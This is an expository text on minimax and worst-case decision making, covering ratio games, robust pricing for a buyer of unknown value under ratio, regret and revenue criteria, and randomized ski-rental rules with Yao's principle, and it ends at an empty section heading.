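The two benchmarks give different values once nature's distributions are restricted. Suppose the decision maker knows that the probability of state 1 lies between 1/2 and 9/10. This knowledge does not help with the hindsight benchmark and the ratio of expectations, since nature can still choose 4/5 and hold every choice to 5/7, but it does help with the known-distribution benchmark. At 1/2, option *b* is best with an expected payoff of 3.5, and *a* has a ratio of 2/3.5 = 4/7. At 9/10, option *a* is best with 2, and *b* has a ratio of 1.5/2 = 3/4. Playing *a* with probability 7/19 guarantees a ratio of 16/19, about 0.84.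 Nature can hold the decision maker to 16/19 by randomizing over distributions, setting the probability of state 1 to 1/2 with probability 7/19 and to 9/10 with probability 12/19.

Hartline and Johnsen use the difference between the benchmarks to prove limits, a method they call dual blends. They look for two mixtures over distributions that generate the same data. In Table A, for example, nature can produce state 1 with probability 4/5 in two ways. It can randomize between two distributions that each make one state certain, which gives an expected benchmark of 14/5, or it can use the single distribution (4/5, 1/5), which gives a benchmark of 2. The decision maker can't tell these apart and earns at most 2 on average, so no choice can guarantee a ratio above 2 ÷ (14/5) = 5/7.

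The main application is the sale of one item to one of two buyers whose values come independently from the same unknown distribution. One blend draws both values from a uniform distribution with a random upper limit, and the other draws them from a heavy-tailed distribution with a random lower limit. With suitable weights, cut off at the extremes, both blends give the same joint distribution of the two values. Under a standard regularity condition, the method shows that no auction can guarantee more than 18/23 (about 0.78) of the revenue attainable when the distribution is known. The best auction among those that treat all scales alike guarantees about 0.52, so the bound left a wide gap.

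### Ratio games

A ratio game has a payoff *P*(*p*, *q*)/*Q*(*p*, *q*), where *P* and *Q* are expected entries of two tables and *Q* is positive. The worst-case ratio, scored by the ratio of expectations, is the special case in which the second table's entries depend only on the state. In general they can depend on both players' choices. For example, a firm that cares about profit per year and chooses among projects of different lengths divides expected profit by expected duration, and its choice of project affects both.

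The theory began with von Neumann's growth model of 1937, translated into English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). Each production process uses up fixed quantities of goods and produces others. One player chooses how intensively to run each process, and the other chooses the prices of the goods. At the saddle point, the total value of output divided by the total value of input equals both the factor by which the economy grows each period and the factor by which interest multiplies a loan.

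We can read Table A as such an economy. Let both processes use up 2 units of the first good and 6 of the second, and let *a* produce (2, 2) and *b* produce (1, 6). Running them at intensities 3/7 and 4/7 produces 10/7 and 30/7 units, which is 5/7 of the input of each good. At prices of 4/5 and 1/5, which are the reweighted probabilities, each process has an input worth 14/5 and an output worth 2, so the ratio is again 5/7. The economy therefore shrinks by 2/7 each period. Von Neumann allowed for this, because his model does not require the processes to be productive. He also noted that if every input equals 1, the denominator is always 1 and the problem becomes the ordinary game of 1928.

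Loomis's 1946 theorem, whose proof is reused for the minimax theorem, states the result without the economics. For any payoff table *U* and any table *C* of the same size with all entries positive, there are a number *v*, a mixture of rows and a mixture of columns that satisfy two conditions. In every column, the row mixture's expected entry in *U* is at least *v* times its expected entry in *C*. In every row, the column mixture's expected entry in *U* is at most *v* times its expected entry in *C*. If every entry of *C* is 1, this is the minimax theorem.

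Von Stengel gives a short derivation in the other direction, from the minimax theorem to Loomis's. The value of the ordinary game with entries *U* − *vC* is positive when *v* is a large negative number and negative when *v* is a large positive number. It changes continuously with *v*, so it is zero for some *v*. The optimal mixtures for that *v* are the ones Loomis's theorem requires. There is only one such *v*, because raising *v* lowers every entry and therefore the value.

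Schroeder made this into a test and a method of computation in *Linear Programming Solutions to Ratio Games* (1970). In the form that Chandra, Craven and Mond (1986) give in *Generalized Fractional Programming Duality*, the criterion is:

*A number v is the value of the game P/Q, with optimal strategies p and q, if and only if the game P − vQ has value zero with the same optimal strategies.*

The reason is that *Q* is positive, so *P*/*Q* is at least *v* exactly when *P* − *vQ* is at least 0. To check 5/7 in Table A, subtract 5/7 of the benchmark from each payoff:

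| Payoff − (5/7) × benchmark | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4/7 | −16/7 |
| *b* | −3/7 | 12/7 |

Playing *a* with probability 3/7 gives an average of (12 − 12)/49 = 0 in state 1 and (−48 + 48)/49 = 0 in state 2. If nature plays state 1 with probability 4/5, both rows average 0. The value is therefore zero, as the criterion requires. Nature's optimal mixture here is the reweighted one, (4/5, 1/5), because the payoffs in the game *P* − *vQ* have not been divided by the benchmark.

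For other *v* between 0 and 1, the value of the subtracted game is 2 − 14*v*/5. At *v* = 1/2 it is 0.6, so the decision maker can guarantee more than half the benchmark. At *v* = 1 it is −0.8. The entries at *v* = 1 are payoffs minus the full benchmark, or regrets with the sign reversed, so 0.8 is the smallest worst-case expected regret that a mixture can achieve. The same family of games therefore solves both problems, with the value at *v* = 1 giving the regret and the *v* at which the value is 0 giving the ratio.

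Schroeder's method solves a sequence of linear programs for different *v* until the value is as close to zero as desired. When the table has a benchmark for each state, one can divide by the benchmarks and solve a single program instead. The sequence is useful when the denominator depends on both players' choices, as in von Neumann's economy and some games that move between states over time.

Chandra and colleagues extend the criterion to curved functions. Their decision maker wants to keep the largest of several ratios small, where each ratio is a convex function of the decision divided by a positive concave one. Choosing the worst ratio is the same as letting an opponent mix over the ratios, so the problem is a ratio game. If the decisions form a compact convex set, the two orders of moves give the same value by Sion's theorem. (Where a denominator is truly curved, its numerator must also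 be positive.)

### Cost-to-score ratios

Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, use the same structure to study how hard a computation is. Here the decision maker picks a randomized algorithm and nature picks the input. Each algorithm has a cost, such as the number of input bits it reads, and a score for how well it answers. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, the possible algorithms form a convex set, and cost and score are continuous and linear in each side's choice. Then

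$$\inf_R \max_x \frac{\text{cost}(R,x)}{\text{score}(R,x)} \;=\; \max_\mu \inf_R \frac{\text{cost}(R,\mu)}{\text{score}(R,\mu)},$$

where *R* is an algorithm, *x* an input and *μ* a distribution over inputs. The cost is positive, and the ratio counts as infinite if the score is zero or negative. The set of algorithms need not be compact.

The proof uses the fact that a ratio of averages lies between the individual ratios. This implies that a convex function divided by a concave one is quasiconvex, and a concave function divided by a convex one is quasiconcave. A more general version of the theorem therefore allows the cost to be convex in the algorithm and concave in the distribution, and the score to be concave in the algorithm and convex in the distribution. Ben-David and Blais regard this as a standard extension of Sion's theorem and consider its use for algorithms their main contribution.

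The use concerns a weakness in Yao's principle, the standard way to show that randomized algorithms are slow by finding a distribution of inputs that is hard for all of them. For a function with a yes-or-no answer, an algorithm has bias *γ* if it is right with probability (1 + *γ*)/2, so guessing has bias 0 and perfect answers have bias 1. Yao's principle gives a hard distribution for each target bias, but the distribution may change with the target. One that is hard for accurate algorithms might include a few trivial inputs, which would let an algorithm achieve a slight bias with almost no work. That causes trouble in proofs about many copies of a problem, since with enough copies at least one is likely to be trivial.

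Ben-David and Blais find one distribution that is hard at every bias. If *R*(*f*) is the worst-case cost of computing the function *f* with error at most 1/3, then any algorithm with bias *γ* on their distribution costs at least a constant times *γ*²*R*(*f*). The square is natural because a majority vote needs about 1/*γ*² repetitions to turn a bias of *γ* into reliable answers.

The proof requires a score that grows in proportion to the number of repetitions. Plain bias grows too slowly, and squared bias has the wrong shape for the minimax theorem. Ben-David and Blais instead let algorithms report a confidence. An algorithm that gives the correct answer a probability of *c* scores 1 − √((1 − *c*)/*c*). For example, a forecast of 0.9 scores 2/3 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, which averages 0.4 if it is right nine times in ten.

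The result then follows in three steps. First, repeating an algorithm with score *σ* about 2/*σ* times can raise the score above 0.85, so no algorithm can have a worst-case cost-to-score ratio far below *R*(*f*). Second, by the ratio theorem, there is a single distribution on which every algorithm obeys the same lower bound. Third, an algorithm with bias *γ* on this distribution can be converted into a forecaster with a score of at least *γ*²/2, so its cost must be at least a constant times *γ*²*R*(*f*). The full proof must treat the number of repetitions more carefully, because the score can differ from input to input.

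The same approach works for communication between two parties, for circuits and for quantum algorithms, where the loss is roughly *γ* instead of *γ*². It also strengthens Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. In that lemma, if every small circuit makes mistakes on a noticeable share of inputs, there is a sizable group of inputs on which no small circuit does much better than guessing. In earlier versions, the group could depend on what counts as "much better". Ben-David and Blais prove that one group works for every such threshold, with the limit on circuit size shrinking as the threshold does.

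They also show why the bound uses *γ*²*R*(*f*) and not the exact worst-case cost at each bias. In one example, the first bit of the input selects one of two tasks, finding the parity of *m* other bits or the majority among *m*² bits. Parity requires about *m* queries for even a slight bias. Majority requires about *m*² queries for an accurate answer, but only one for a slight bias. If a distribution ever selects majority, two queries are enough for some small bias. If it never does, *m* queries are enough for a perfect answer. So no single distribution is as hard as the worst case at every bias.

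## Worked example: pricing for a buyer of unknown value

A seller has one item and one possible buyer. The buyer will pay up to *v* for it, and the seller knows only that *v* lies between 1 and some larger number *h*. The seller posts a price *p*. If *p* ≤ *v*, the buyer takes the item and the revenue is *p*; otherwise the revenue is 0. A seller who knew *v* would charge exactly *v*, so the benchmark revenue is *v*.

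Hartline solves this problem under three criteria: maximizing guaranteed revenue, maximizing the worst-case ratio of revenue to benchmark, and minimizing worst-case regret, where regret is the benchmark minus the revenue.

Hartline lets nature choose any distribution of values and takes the best revenue for that distribution as the benchmark. As in Table A, allowing any distribution doesn't change the guaranteed ratio or regret, because the worst case is a distribution with only one possible value.

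### Guaranteed revenue

A price of 1 always sells, so it guarantees a revenue of 1. If *v* = 1, no price yields more than 1. The pair *p* = 1, *v* = 1 is therefore a saddle point, so the game's value is 1 and randomizing the price cannot raise it.

The seller doesn't need to randomize because a buyer with *v* = 1 is the worst case for every price. A buyer with a higher value would accept any price that this buyer accepts. The solution doesn't depend on *h*, so the seller charges 1 even if the buyer might pay a million.

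### The ratio

A price of 1 earns 1/*v* of the benchmark, which can be as low as 1/*h*. Any higher price earns nothing if *v* = 1. The best fixed price therefore guarantees only 1/*h* of the benchmark, which is 0.10 for *h* = 10 and 0.01 for *h* = 100.

A version with three possible values shows how randomizing helps. Suppose *v* is 1, 2 or 4. The ratios are:

| Price | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 |
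|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best fixed price guarantees a ratio of 1/4. If the seller instead charges 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 and 4 with probability 1/4 each, the expected ratio is 1/2 whatever the buyer's value. No pricing strategy can guarantee more, because if the buyer's value is 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each and 4 with probability 1/2, every price gives an expected ratio of 1/2.

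Eren and Maglaras (2008), in *Monopoly Pricing with Limited Demand Information*, solve the problem for any finite list of prices *p*₁ < … < *p*ₖ by linear programming. Their best ratio can be written as

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_j \dfrac{p_{j+1}-p_j}{p_{j+1}}}.$$

For the list 1, 2, 4, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the best ratio is again 1/2. As the list becomes finer, the sum approaches the integral of 1/*p* from 1 to *h*, which is the natural logarithm ln *h*. The best ratio therefore approaches 1/(1 + ln *h*).

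We can also derive the continuous solution directly. Look for a random price whose expected revenue is the same fraction *ρ* of *v* for every *v*. When *v* = 1, only a price of 1 sells, so the seller must charge 1 with probability *ρ*. When *v* rises by a small amount d*v*, the expected revenue must rise by *ρ* d*v*. The extra revenue comes from prices near *v*, so it equals *v* times their probability, and the price must have density *ρ*/*v* there. The probabilities must add up to 1:

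$$\rho + \int_1^h \frac{\rho}{p}\,dp = \rho\,(1+\ln h) = 1, \qquad \text{so}\qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1+\ln h}.$$

The price of 1 contributes *ρ* to the expected revenue from a buyer with value *v*. Prices above 1 contribute the integral of *p* · *ρ*/*p* from 1 to *v*, which is *ρ*(*v* − 1). The total is *ρv*, as required.

Nature's optimal mixture is a mirror image. It has the same density *ρ*/*v*, but it puts the single lump of probability *ρ* on *h* instead of 1. Against it, a price *p* has the expected ratio

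$$p\left(\int_p^h \frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{\rho}{v}\,dv + \frac{\rho}{h}\right) = p\,\rho\left(\frac1p-\frac1h+\frac1h\right) = \rho.$$

Every price does equally well, so no pricing rule can guarantee more than *ρ*.

For *h* = 10, the best random price guarantees the seller 0.30 of the buyer's value, compared with 0.10 for the best fixed price. For *h* = 100, the guarantees are 0.18 and 0.01. With *h* = 10, the seller charges exactly 1 about 30% of the time, between 1 and 2 about 21%, between 2 and 5 about 28%, and between 5 and 10 about 21%.

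The reweighting used for any worst-case ratio turns nature's mixture into a distribution in which the value is at least *p* with probability 1/*p*. Economists call it an equal-revenue distribution, because every price earns 1 on average. The average value is 1 + ln *h*, so the ratio of expected revenue to expected value is again 1/(1 + ln *h*).

Eren and Maglaras interpret the probabilities as shares of time. A shop with a stream of customers can offer each price for its share of the season. If all the customers have the same unknown value, which is the worst case, the shop earns the fraction *ρ* of the best revenue without relying on a single random draw. They favour the ratio because it separates bad market conditions from bad decisions: if every customer's value is 1, even a fully informed seller earns little.

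### Regret

With a fixed price *p* above 1, the seller loses the sale if *v* is just below *p*, and the regret is almost *p*. If *v* = *h*, the seller charges too little and the regret is *h* − *p*. For *h* of 2 or more, the price *p* = *h*/2 minimizes the largest regret, which is then *h*/2.

Randomizing reduces the maximum regret to *h*/*e*, where *e* ≈ 2.718, provided *h* is at least *e*. The seller draws the price from the interval between *h*/*e* and *h* with density 1/*p*, which integrates to ln *e* = 1. A buyer with a value *v* above *h*/*e* pays *v* − *h*/*e* on average, so the regret is exactly *h*/*e*. A buyer with a lower value never buys, but the regret is then only *v*, which is less than *h*/*e*. Bergemann and Schlag (2008) studied this criterion in *Pricing without Priors* and point out that the optimal prices exclude buyers with low values because those buyers cannot cause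 much regret.

Nature can guarantee an expected regret of at least *h*/*e* with another equal-revenue distribution. It draws *v* between *h*/*e* and *h* so that, for each price *p* in that range, the value is at least *p* with probability (*h*/*e*)/*p*. This leaves probability 1/*e* on *h* itself. Every price in the range earns *h*/*e* on average, and any other price earns less. The average value is 2*h*/*e*, so the expected regret is at least 2*h*/*e* − *h*/*e* = *h*/*e* whatever the seller does.

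If *h* is below *e*, the density 1/*p* between 1 and *h* integrates to ln *h*, which is less than 1. The seller charges 1 with the remaining probability, 1 − ln *h*, and the regret is ln *h*.

### How each solution scores on the other criteria

For *h* = 10, the three solutions compare as follows:

| Pricing rule | Guaranteed revenue | Guaranteed ratio | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 9 |
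| Best random price for the ratio | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.97 |
| Best random price for regret | 0 | 0 | 3.68 |

The differences grow with *h*. For *h* = 100, the largest regret is 99 for the price of 1, 82.2 for the ratio rule and 36.8 for the regret rule. The regret rule's worst-case revenue is zero because it never charges less than *h*/*e*.

Randomizing the price improves the worst-case ratio and regret, but not the worst-case revenue. As with any worst-case ratio, a fixed price could be part of a saddle point only if it were best for every value, and no price is. The same holds for regret, because a seller who knows *v* can always reduce it to 0. A price of 1 has its worst ratio and its largest regret at *v* = *h*, while a higher price earns nothing when *v* is just below it. For *h* = 100, randomizing multiplies the guaranteed ratio by about 18 but reduces the largest regret by only about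 a quarter.

In *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024) ask whether a seller must choose among the criteria. They score each rule on each criterion by how close it comes to the best possible result, as a percentage. In the table above, the price of 1 scores 33% on the ratio and 41% on regret (the lowest possible regret, 3.68, divided by its own, 9). The ratio rule scores 30% on revenue and 53% on regret, and the regret rule scores 0% on both revenue and the ratio.

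A rule designed for all three criteria does better. To find it, Anunrojwong and colleagues use a linear program to test whether some random price reaches a given percentage on every criterion, and search for the highest percentage that works. For *h* = 10 that percentage is about 58%. The rule charges 1 with probability 0.58, a price between 3.3 and 7.7 with probability 0.15, and a price between 7.7 and 10 with probability 0.27. It guarantees a revenue of 0.58 and a ratio of 0.18, and keeps regret to at most 6.3.

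The compromise loses less when the seller knows more about the buyer. If the seller knows the mean and the highest possible value, a single rule reaches at least 92% on all three criteria in every case that Anunrojwong and colleagues computed. The rules designed for revenue, regret and the ratio alone fall as low as 58%, 44% and 68%. In the example with *h* = 10, where information is scarcer, a seller who cares only about guaranteed revenue gives up 42% of it by using the compromise.

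### Where zero lies

This example illustrates the objection that a ratio depends on where zero is set. Suppose a sponsor pays the seller 0.50 whether or not the item sells. This adds 0.50 to every payoff and to the benchmark, so regret doesn't change, and the price of 1 still has the highest guaranteed payoff. But the payment changes the prices that the ratio criterion recommends, even though it doesn't depend on the price. For *h* = 10, the best ratio rises from 0.30 to 1.5/(1.5 + ln 10) = 0.39, and the probability of charging 1 falls from 0.30 to 0.09.

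Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) explain in *Quantifying Inefficiency* when this matters. Calling an outcome "4/3 times as bad" as the best one makes sense for total driving time, because zero minutes is a meaningful reference point, but not for utilities, which have no natural zero. They note that Luce and Raiffa dismissed the arbitrary zero as harmless in applications of utility theory, and reply that it matters for guarantees stated as ratios. Their measure of inefficiency is the average loss per person after rescaling each person's utility. Because this loss is a difference rather than a ratio, it doesn't depend on where zero is set.

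Game theorists face the same problem with the price of anarchy, the worst-case ratio between total welfare at equilibrium and the best possible welfare. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) notes that rescaling or shifting a player's utility changes this ratio but not the equilibria, and proposes a version of the ratio that these changes don't affect.

Hartline's reply, that the status quo of no sale and no revenue sets the zero point, also applies to the sponsor's payment. The seller receives the 0.50 even without a sale, so it is part of the status quo and the seller should leave it out of the ratio. A cost of 0.50 for each item sold does count, because the seller avoids it by not selling. Profits then range from 0.50 to 9.50, and the best ratio falls to 1/(1 + ln 19) = 0.25.

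### When the seller knows the mean and variance

A seller often knows some statistics about buyers, such as their average value. Nature must then choose a distribution that matches them, rather than any value at all, and randomizing the price can raise even the guaranteed revenue. *Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (Giannakopoulos, Poças and Tsigonias-Dimitriadis, 2019) gives an example in which the value is either certain to be 1, or is 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both distributions have a mean of 1. The best fixed price is 1, which guarantees revenue of 1/2. Charging 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3 earns 2/3 on average under both distributions.

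*Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* (van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden, 2025) finds the best ratio a fixed price can guarantee when the seller knows the mean, the variance and the highest possible value. Suppose instead that the seller doesn't know the variance, and that values lie between 0 and 1 with a mean of ½. For a price *p* below ½, the worst distribution puts some buyers just below *p* and the rest at 1. Only those at 1 buy, and for the mean to be ½ their probability must be about (½ − *p*)/(1 − *p*), so the seller earns *p* times that. A seller who knew the distribution could earn about *p* by charging slightly less, or (½ − *p*)/(1 − *p*) by charging 1. The worst-case ratio is therefore the smaller of *p* and (½ − *p*)/(1 − *p*). It is highest when the two are equal, at *p* = 1 − √½, so the best fixed price is about 0.29 and guarantees about 0.29 of the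 benchmark.

Adding the standard deviation gives these results for the same mean and range:

| Standard deviation | Best fixed price | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ratio is 1 at both ends because the statistics determine the distribution there. Every buyer's value is ½ when there is no spread, and half the buyers have value 0 and half have value 1 when the spread is as large as possible. In between, the best price falls slowly until the standard deviation reaches about 0.32, then jumps because it becomes better to charge more and sell to fewer buyers.

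Van Eck and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed price, nature's worst distribution is the same for revenue as for the ratio. The two criteria still lead to different prices because the seller maximizes a different quantity under each. Compared with the revenue criterion, the ratio criterion leads to a higher price when the best prices are low and a lower price when they are high.

Without the upper limit on values, the best fixed price guarantees only 0.17 when the mean and standard deviation are both ½. Giannakopoulos and colleagues solve this case in terms of *r*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The best fixed price guarantees about 1/(1 + 4*r*²) when *r* is large. No random price can guarantee more than 1/(1 + ln(1 + *r*²)), and a random price designed in earlier work to guarantee revenue comes close to this limit for very large *r*. For *r* = 1, their random price guarantees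 0.28 and the limit is 0.59. For *r* = 10, the best fixed price guarantees 0.0025, the random price guarantees 0.11, and the limit is 0.18.

The limit comes from an equal-revenue mixture like the earlier ones. Nature randomizes over distributions in which the buyer's value is either 0 or one large number, all with the same mean. The seller could earn the whole mean by charging the large number if they knew which distribution nature had drawn. Without knowing it, the seller earns the same small fraction of the mean at every price from the mean up to the highest possible value, and less at any lower price.

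Even if the seller knows every moment of the buyer's value (the averages of the value, its square, its cube and so on), no random price guarantees a positive ratio in every case. Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization*, construct any number *N* of distributions that agree on every moment. For each distribution, nearly all the possible revenue comes from prices in a separate interval. Any random price falls in at least one of these intervals with probability 1/*N* or less, so it does badly against that interval's distribution. These distributions must have a large *r*, since the random price of Giannakopoulos and colleagues guarantees a positive ratio for any given *r*.

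An assumption about the shape of the distribution can help more, especially if the seller can observe a second buyer's bid. In the two-buyer sale described earlier, the assumption is regularity, which means that revenue is a concave function of the probability of sale. Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2025), in *Scale-robust Auctions*, find the best auction among those that never sell to the lower bidder. With probability 0.806, the higher bidder pays the other's bid. Otherwise, the seller offers the higher bidder the item at 2.447 times the other's bid. This guarantees 0.524 of the best revenue whether the item is worth cents or millions, because the seller sets the price from the second bid instead of a known range of values.

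## Online decisions: renting or buying, and adversaries that see the coin

A seller with one item sets a single price and then learns whether the buyer accepts. Many other decisions require a series of choices, each made before the decision maker learns what comes next. Computer scientists call a rule for making such choices an online algorithm. Here, "online" means that the rule cannot wait for later information or undo an earlier choice.

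The standard first example is ski rental, which Borodin and Pankratov (2019) use to introduce the field in *Online Algorithms*. A skier stays at a resort until the weather turns bad, and nobody knows when that will be. Each morning the skier can rent skis for 1, or buy them for *B*, a whole number, and never rent again. The benchmark is what a skier who knew the season would last *g* days would pay, which is the smaller of *g* and *B*. That skier would rent throughout a short season and buy on the first morning of a long one. The same problem arises whenever the choice is between a recurring expense and a large one-time expense, in money or in time. For instance, a program waiting for a shared resource can keep checking for it, which wastes time for as long as it waits, or spend a fixed amount of time handing the processor to another program.

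Because this is a cost problem, max and min trade places. The score is the competitive ratio, and lower is better.

### Skis that cost two days' rent

Let *B* be 2. A skier who buys on day 1 pays 2, which is twice the benchmark if the season lasts one day and equal to it otherwise. A skier who buys on day 2 pays 1 if the season lasts one day, which equals the benchmark. In a longer season, that skier pays 1 + 2 = 3, while the benchmark is 2.

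| Ratio to the benchmark | One-day season | Longer season |
|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Buy on day 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The best fixed rule is to buy on day 2, which guarantees a ratio of at most 1.5. If the skier instead buys on day 1 with probability *p* and on day 2 otherwise, the expected ratio is 1 + *p* in a one-day season and 1.5 − *p*/2 in a longer one. Both equal 4/3 when *p* = 1/3.

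Nature can force the skier's expected ratio to be at least 4/3 by making the season last one day with probability 1/3 and three days with probability 2/3. Buying on day 1, buying on day 2 and never buying all have an expected ratio of 4/3, and buying on day 3 has 5/3. The long season must last at least three days, because if it lasted two, a skier who never bought would pay exactly the benchmark in both seasons.

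### Any price

A fixed rule is a choice of day *i* on which the skier buys if the season is still going. In the worst case, the season ends that evening. The skier has then paid *i* − 1 + *B*, while the benchmark is the smaller of *i* and *B*. If *i* is at most *B*, the ratio is 1 + (*B* − 1)/*i*, which falls as *i* grows. If *i* is at least *B*, the ratio is (*i* − 1 + *B*)/*B*, which rises. The best day to buy is therefore *B*, which guarantees a ratio of at most 2 − 1/*B*. Under this rule, the skier rents until one more day's rent would bring the total to the price of the skis, and then buys.

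To find the best random rule, look for one whose expected cost is the same multiple *c* of the benchmark in every season. Let *s*₍g₎ be the probability that the skier has still not bought by the end of day *g*, so *s*₀ = 1. On day *g* the skier buys with probability *s*₍g−1₎ − *s*₍g₎ and rents with probability *s*₍g₎. The benchmark rises by 1 on each of the first *B* days, so each of those days must add exactly *c* to the expected cost:

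$$B\,(s_{g-1}-s_g) + s_g = c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c - s_g = \frac{B}{B-1}\,(c - s_{g-1}).$$

So the difference *c* − *s*₍g₎ grows by the factor *B*/(*B* − 1) every day. It starts at *c* − 1 and must reach *c* on day *B*, by which time the skier has certainly bought. Hence

$$c = (c-1)\left(\frac{B}{B-1}\right)^{B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{1}{1-(1-1/B)^B}.$$

After day *B*, neither the cost nor the benchmark changes, so the same ratio holds for every longer season. For *B* = 2 the formula gives 4/3 again. For *B* = 10 it gives 1.54, compared with 1.9 for the best fixed rule. For *B* = 10, the skier buys on the first day with probability 6%, and this probability grows by a ninth each day to reach 15% on day 10.

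As *B* grows, (1 − 1/*B*)^*B* approaches 1/*e*, and the ratio approaches *e*/(*e* − 1), about 1.58. *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* obtains this ratio for the waiting program and for a problem of shared computer memory. In the limit, with time treated as continuous and measured in units of the purchase price, the rule buys by time *t* with probability (*e*^*t* − 1)/(*e* − 1), for *t* up to 1.

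### Yao's principle

The random rule guarantees *c*, but the derivation doesn't show that *c* is the best possible guarantee. The usual tool for that is a principle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977:

*Fix any probability distribution over inputs. No randomized algorithm has a competitive ratio below the expected cost of the best deterministic algorithm for that distribution, divided by the expected benchmark.*

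For the proof, suppose a randomized algorithm *R* has competitive ratio *c*, so its expected cost on each input *x* is at most *c* times the benchmark OPT(*x*). Think of *R* as a random draw of a deterministic algorithm *A*. Then

$$c\;\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{OPT}(x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_A[\mathrm{cost}(A,x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_A\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{cost}(A,x)] \;\ge\; \min_A\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{cost}(A,x)].$$

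The first step averages the guarantee over the inputs. The second swaps the order of averaging, which requires the input to be independent of the algorithm's draw. The third holds because an average is never below its smallest term. Dividing by the expected benchmark gives the principle. *A Simple and General Problem and its Optimal Randomized Online Algorithm Design* (Zhang, 2015) proves a version that averages the ratios themselves, and notes that this version is a special case of the inequality between maxmin and minmax.

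For ski rental, suppose the season ends after each day with probability 1/*B*. On any morning of the season, an average of *B* days remain, counting that day. Renting to the end therefore costs *B* on average, the same as buying at once. So every rule has an expected cost of *B*, even one that buys after day *B* or never. The season reaches day *k* with probability (1 − 1/*B*)^(*k*−1), and adding these probabilities for the first *B* days gives the expected benchmark, *B*(1 − (1 − 1/*B*)^*B*). Dividing *B* by this benchmark gives the *c* found above, so the random rule is optimal.

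For *B* = 2, nature tosses a fair coin each evening to decide whether the season continues. Every rule then has an expected cost of 2 and the expected benchmark is 1.5, so the ratio is 4/3. Short and long seasons each have probability 1/2. These probabilities come from dividing the earlier 1/3 and 2/3 by their benchmarks, 1 and 2, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The same conversion applies to any worst-case ratio.

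This worst case depends on the length of the season. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (Banerjee, Jiang and Munagala, 2026) evaluates a rule on a season at its full length and at a fixed fraction of that length. Nature picks a distribution of seasons, and the rule succeeds if its ratio is below *e*/(*e* − 1) at one or both lengths. A single rule succeeds against every distribution, by a fixed margin, exactly when the fraction is below about 0.34. If the rule must buy by the time the rent equals the price, the threshold drops to about 0.31, so buying later can help here, although it never does in the ordinary problem.

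Even slight information about the season helps too. In *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (2026), the skier sees a random signal of the season's length before choosing. The best guarantee is about 1.478 for deterministic rules and 1.438 for randomized ones. Randomizing the rule improves the guarantee only a little, probably because the signal is random, so a deterministic rule that follows it already varies from run to run.

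### When the bound is tight

Yao's principle holds for every distribution of inputs, but a poorly chosen one gives a weak bound. If there are finitely many inputs and deterministic algorithms, von Neumann's theorem ensures that some distribution makes the bound tight. Zhang gives a convenient test for confirming that a distribution does this. Suppose a randomized algorithm has the same expected ratio on every input, and a distribution of inputs gives every deterministic algorithm the same expected ratio. Then the two ratios are equal, by the averaging argument in Loomis's proof, and the randomized algorithm and the distribution are both optimal.

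Both halves of the test are necessary. Without the second half, a rule with a constant ratio need not be optimal even if Yao's bound is tight, contrary to Zhang's suspicion. For example, if one option costs twice the benchmark in every state and another costs at most 1.5 times the benchmark, the first has a constant ratio but is the worse choice.

Yao's bound may not be tight when the lists are infinite. Suppose a rule picks a whole number and has a loss of 2 if nature's number is larger and 1 otherwise, as in the larger-number game. The benchmark is always 1. For any probability distribution over nature's numbers, a rule can pick a number large enough to bring its expected loss as close to 1 as desired, so Yao's principle never proves a bound above 1. But nature can also pick a number large enough to bring any given rule's expected loss as close to 2 as desired, so no rule guarantees less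 than 2. This confirms Zhang's conjecture that Yao's principle cannot always prove that an optimal rule is optimal.

*Online Algorithms via Minimax and Posterior Matching* (Kesselheim, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) shows that such cases cannot occur when the number of stages is fixed, the set of available actions is compact, and the cost is continuous in the actions. Suppose that, for every distribution over finitely many inputs, some algorithm that knows the distribution has an expected cost of at most *c* times the expected benchmark. Then a single randomized algorithm has an expected cost of at most *c* times the benchmark on every input. For a finite list of inputs, this follows from von Neumann's theorem, and compactness extends it to infinite lists, much as in Mertens's proof.

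Kesselheim and colleagues use this result to find guarantees instead of limits. Their skier knows the distribution of season lengths and rents until some starting time. From then on, the skier keeps the probability of having bought equal to the current chance that the season will last long enough to justify buying. For every distribution, some starting time keeps the expected cost to at most *e*/(*e* − 1) times the expected benchmark. By the minimax argument, some random rule therefore achieves the same ratio without knowing the distribution.

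For finite problems, a computer can find the best rule. Lhomme, Catusse and Brauner (2024), in *Computational bounds on randomized algorithms for online bin stretching*, study how to pack items that arrive one at a time so that the fullest bin stays as low as possible. They restrict nature to a finite list of item sizes and solve the game by linear programming. The restriction can only weaken nature, so the lower bounds they find also hold without it. No random rule can guarantee a ratio below 7/6 with two bins, 19/16 with three or 11/9 with four.

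### Three adversaries

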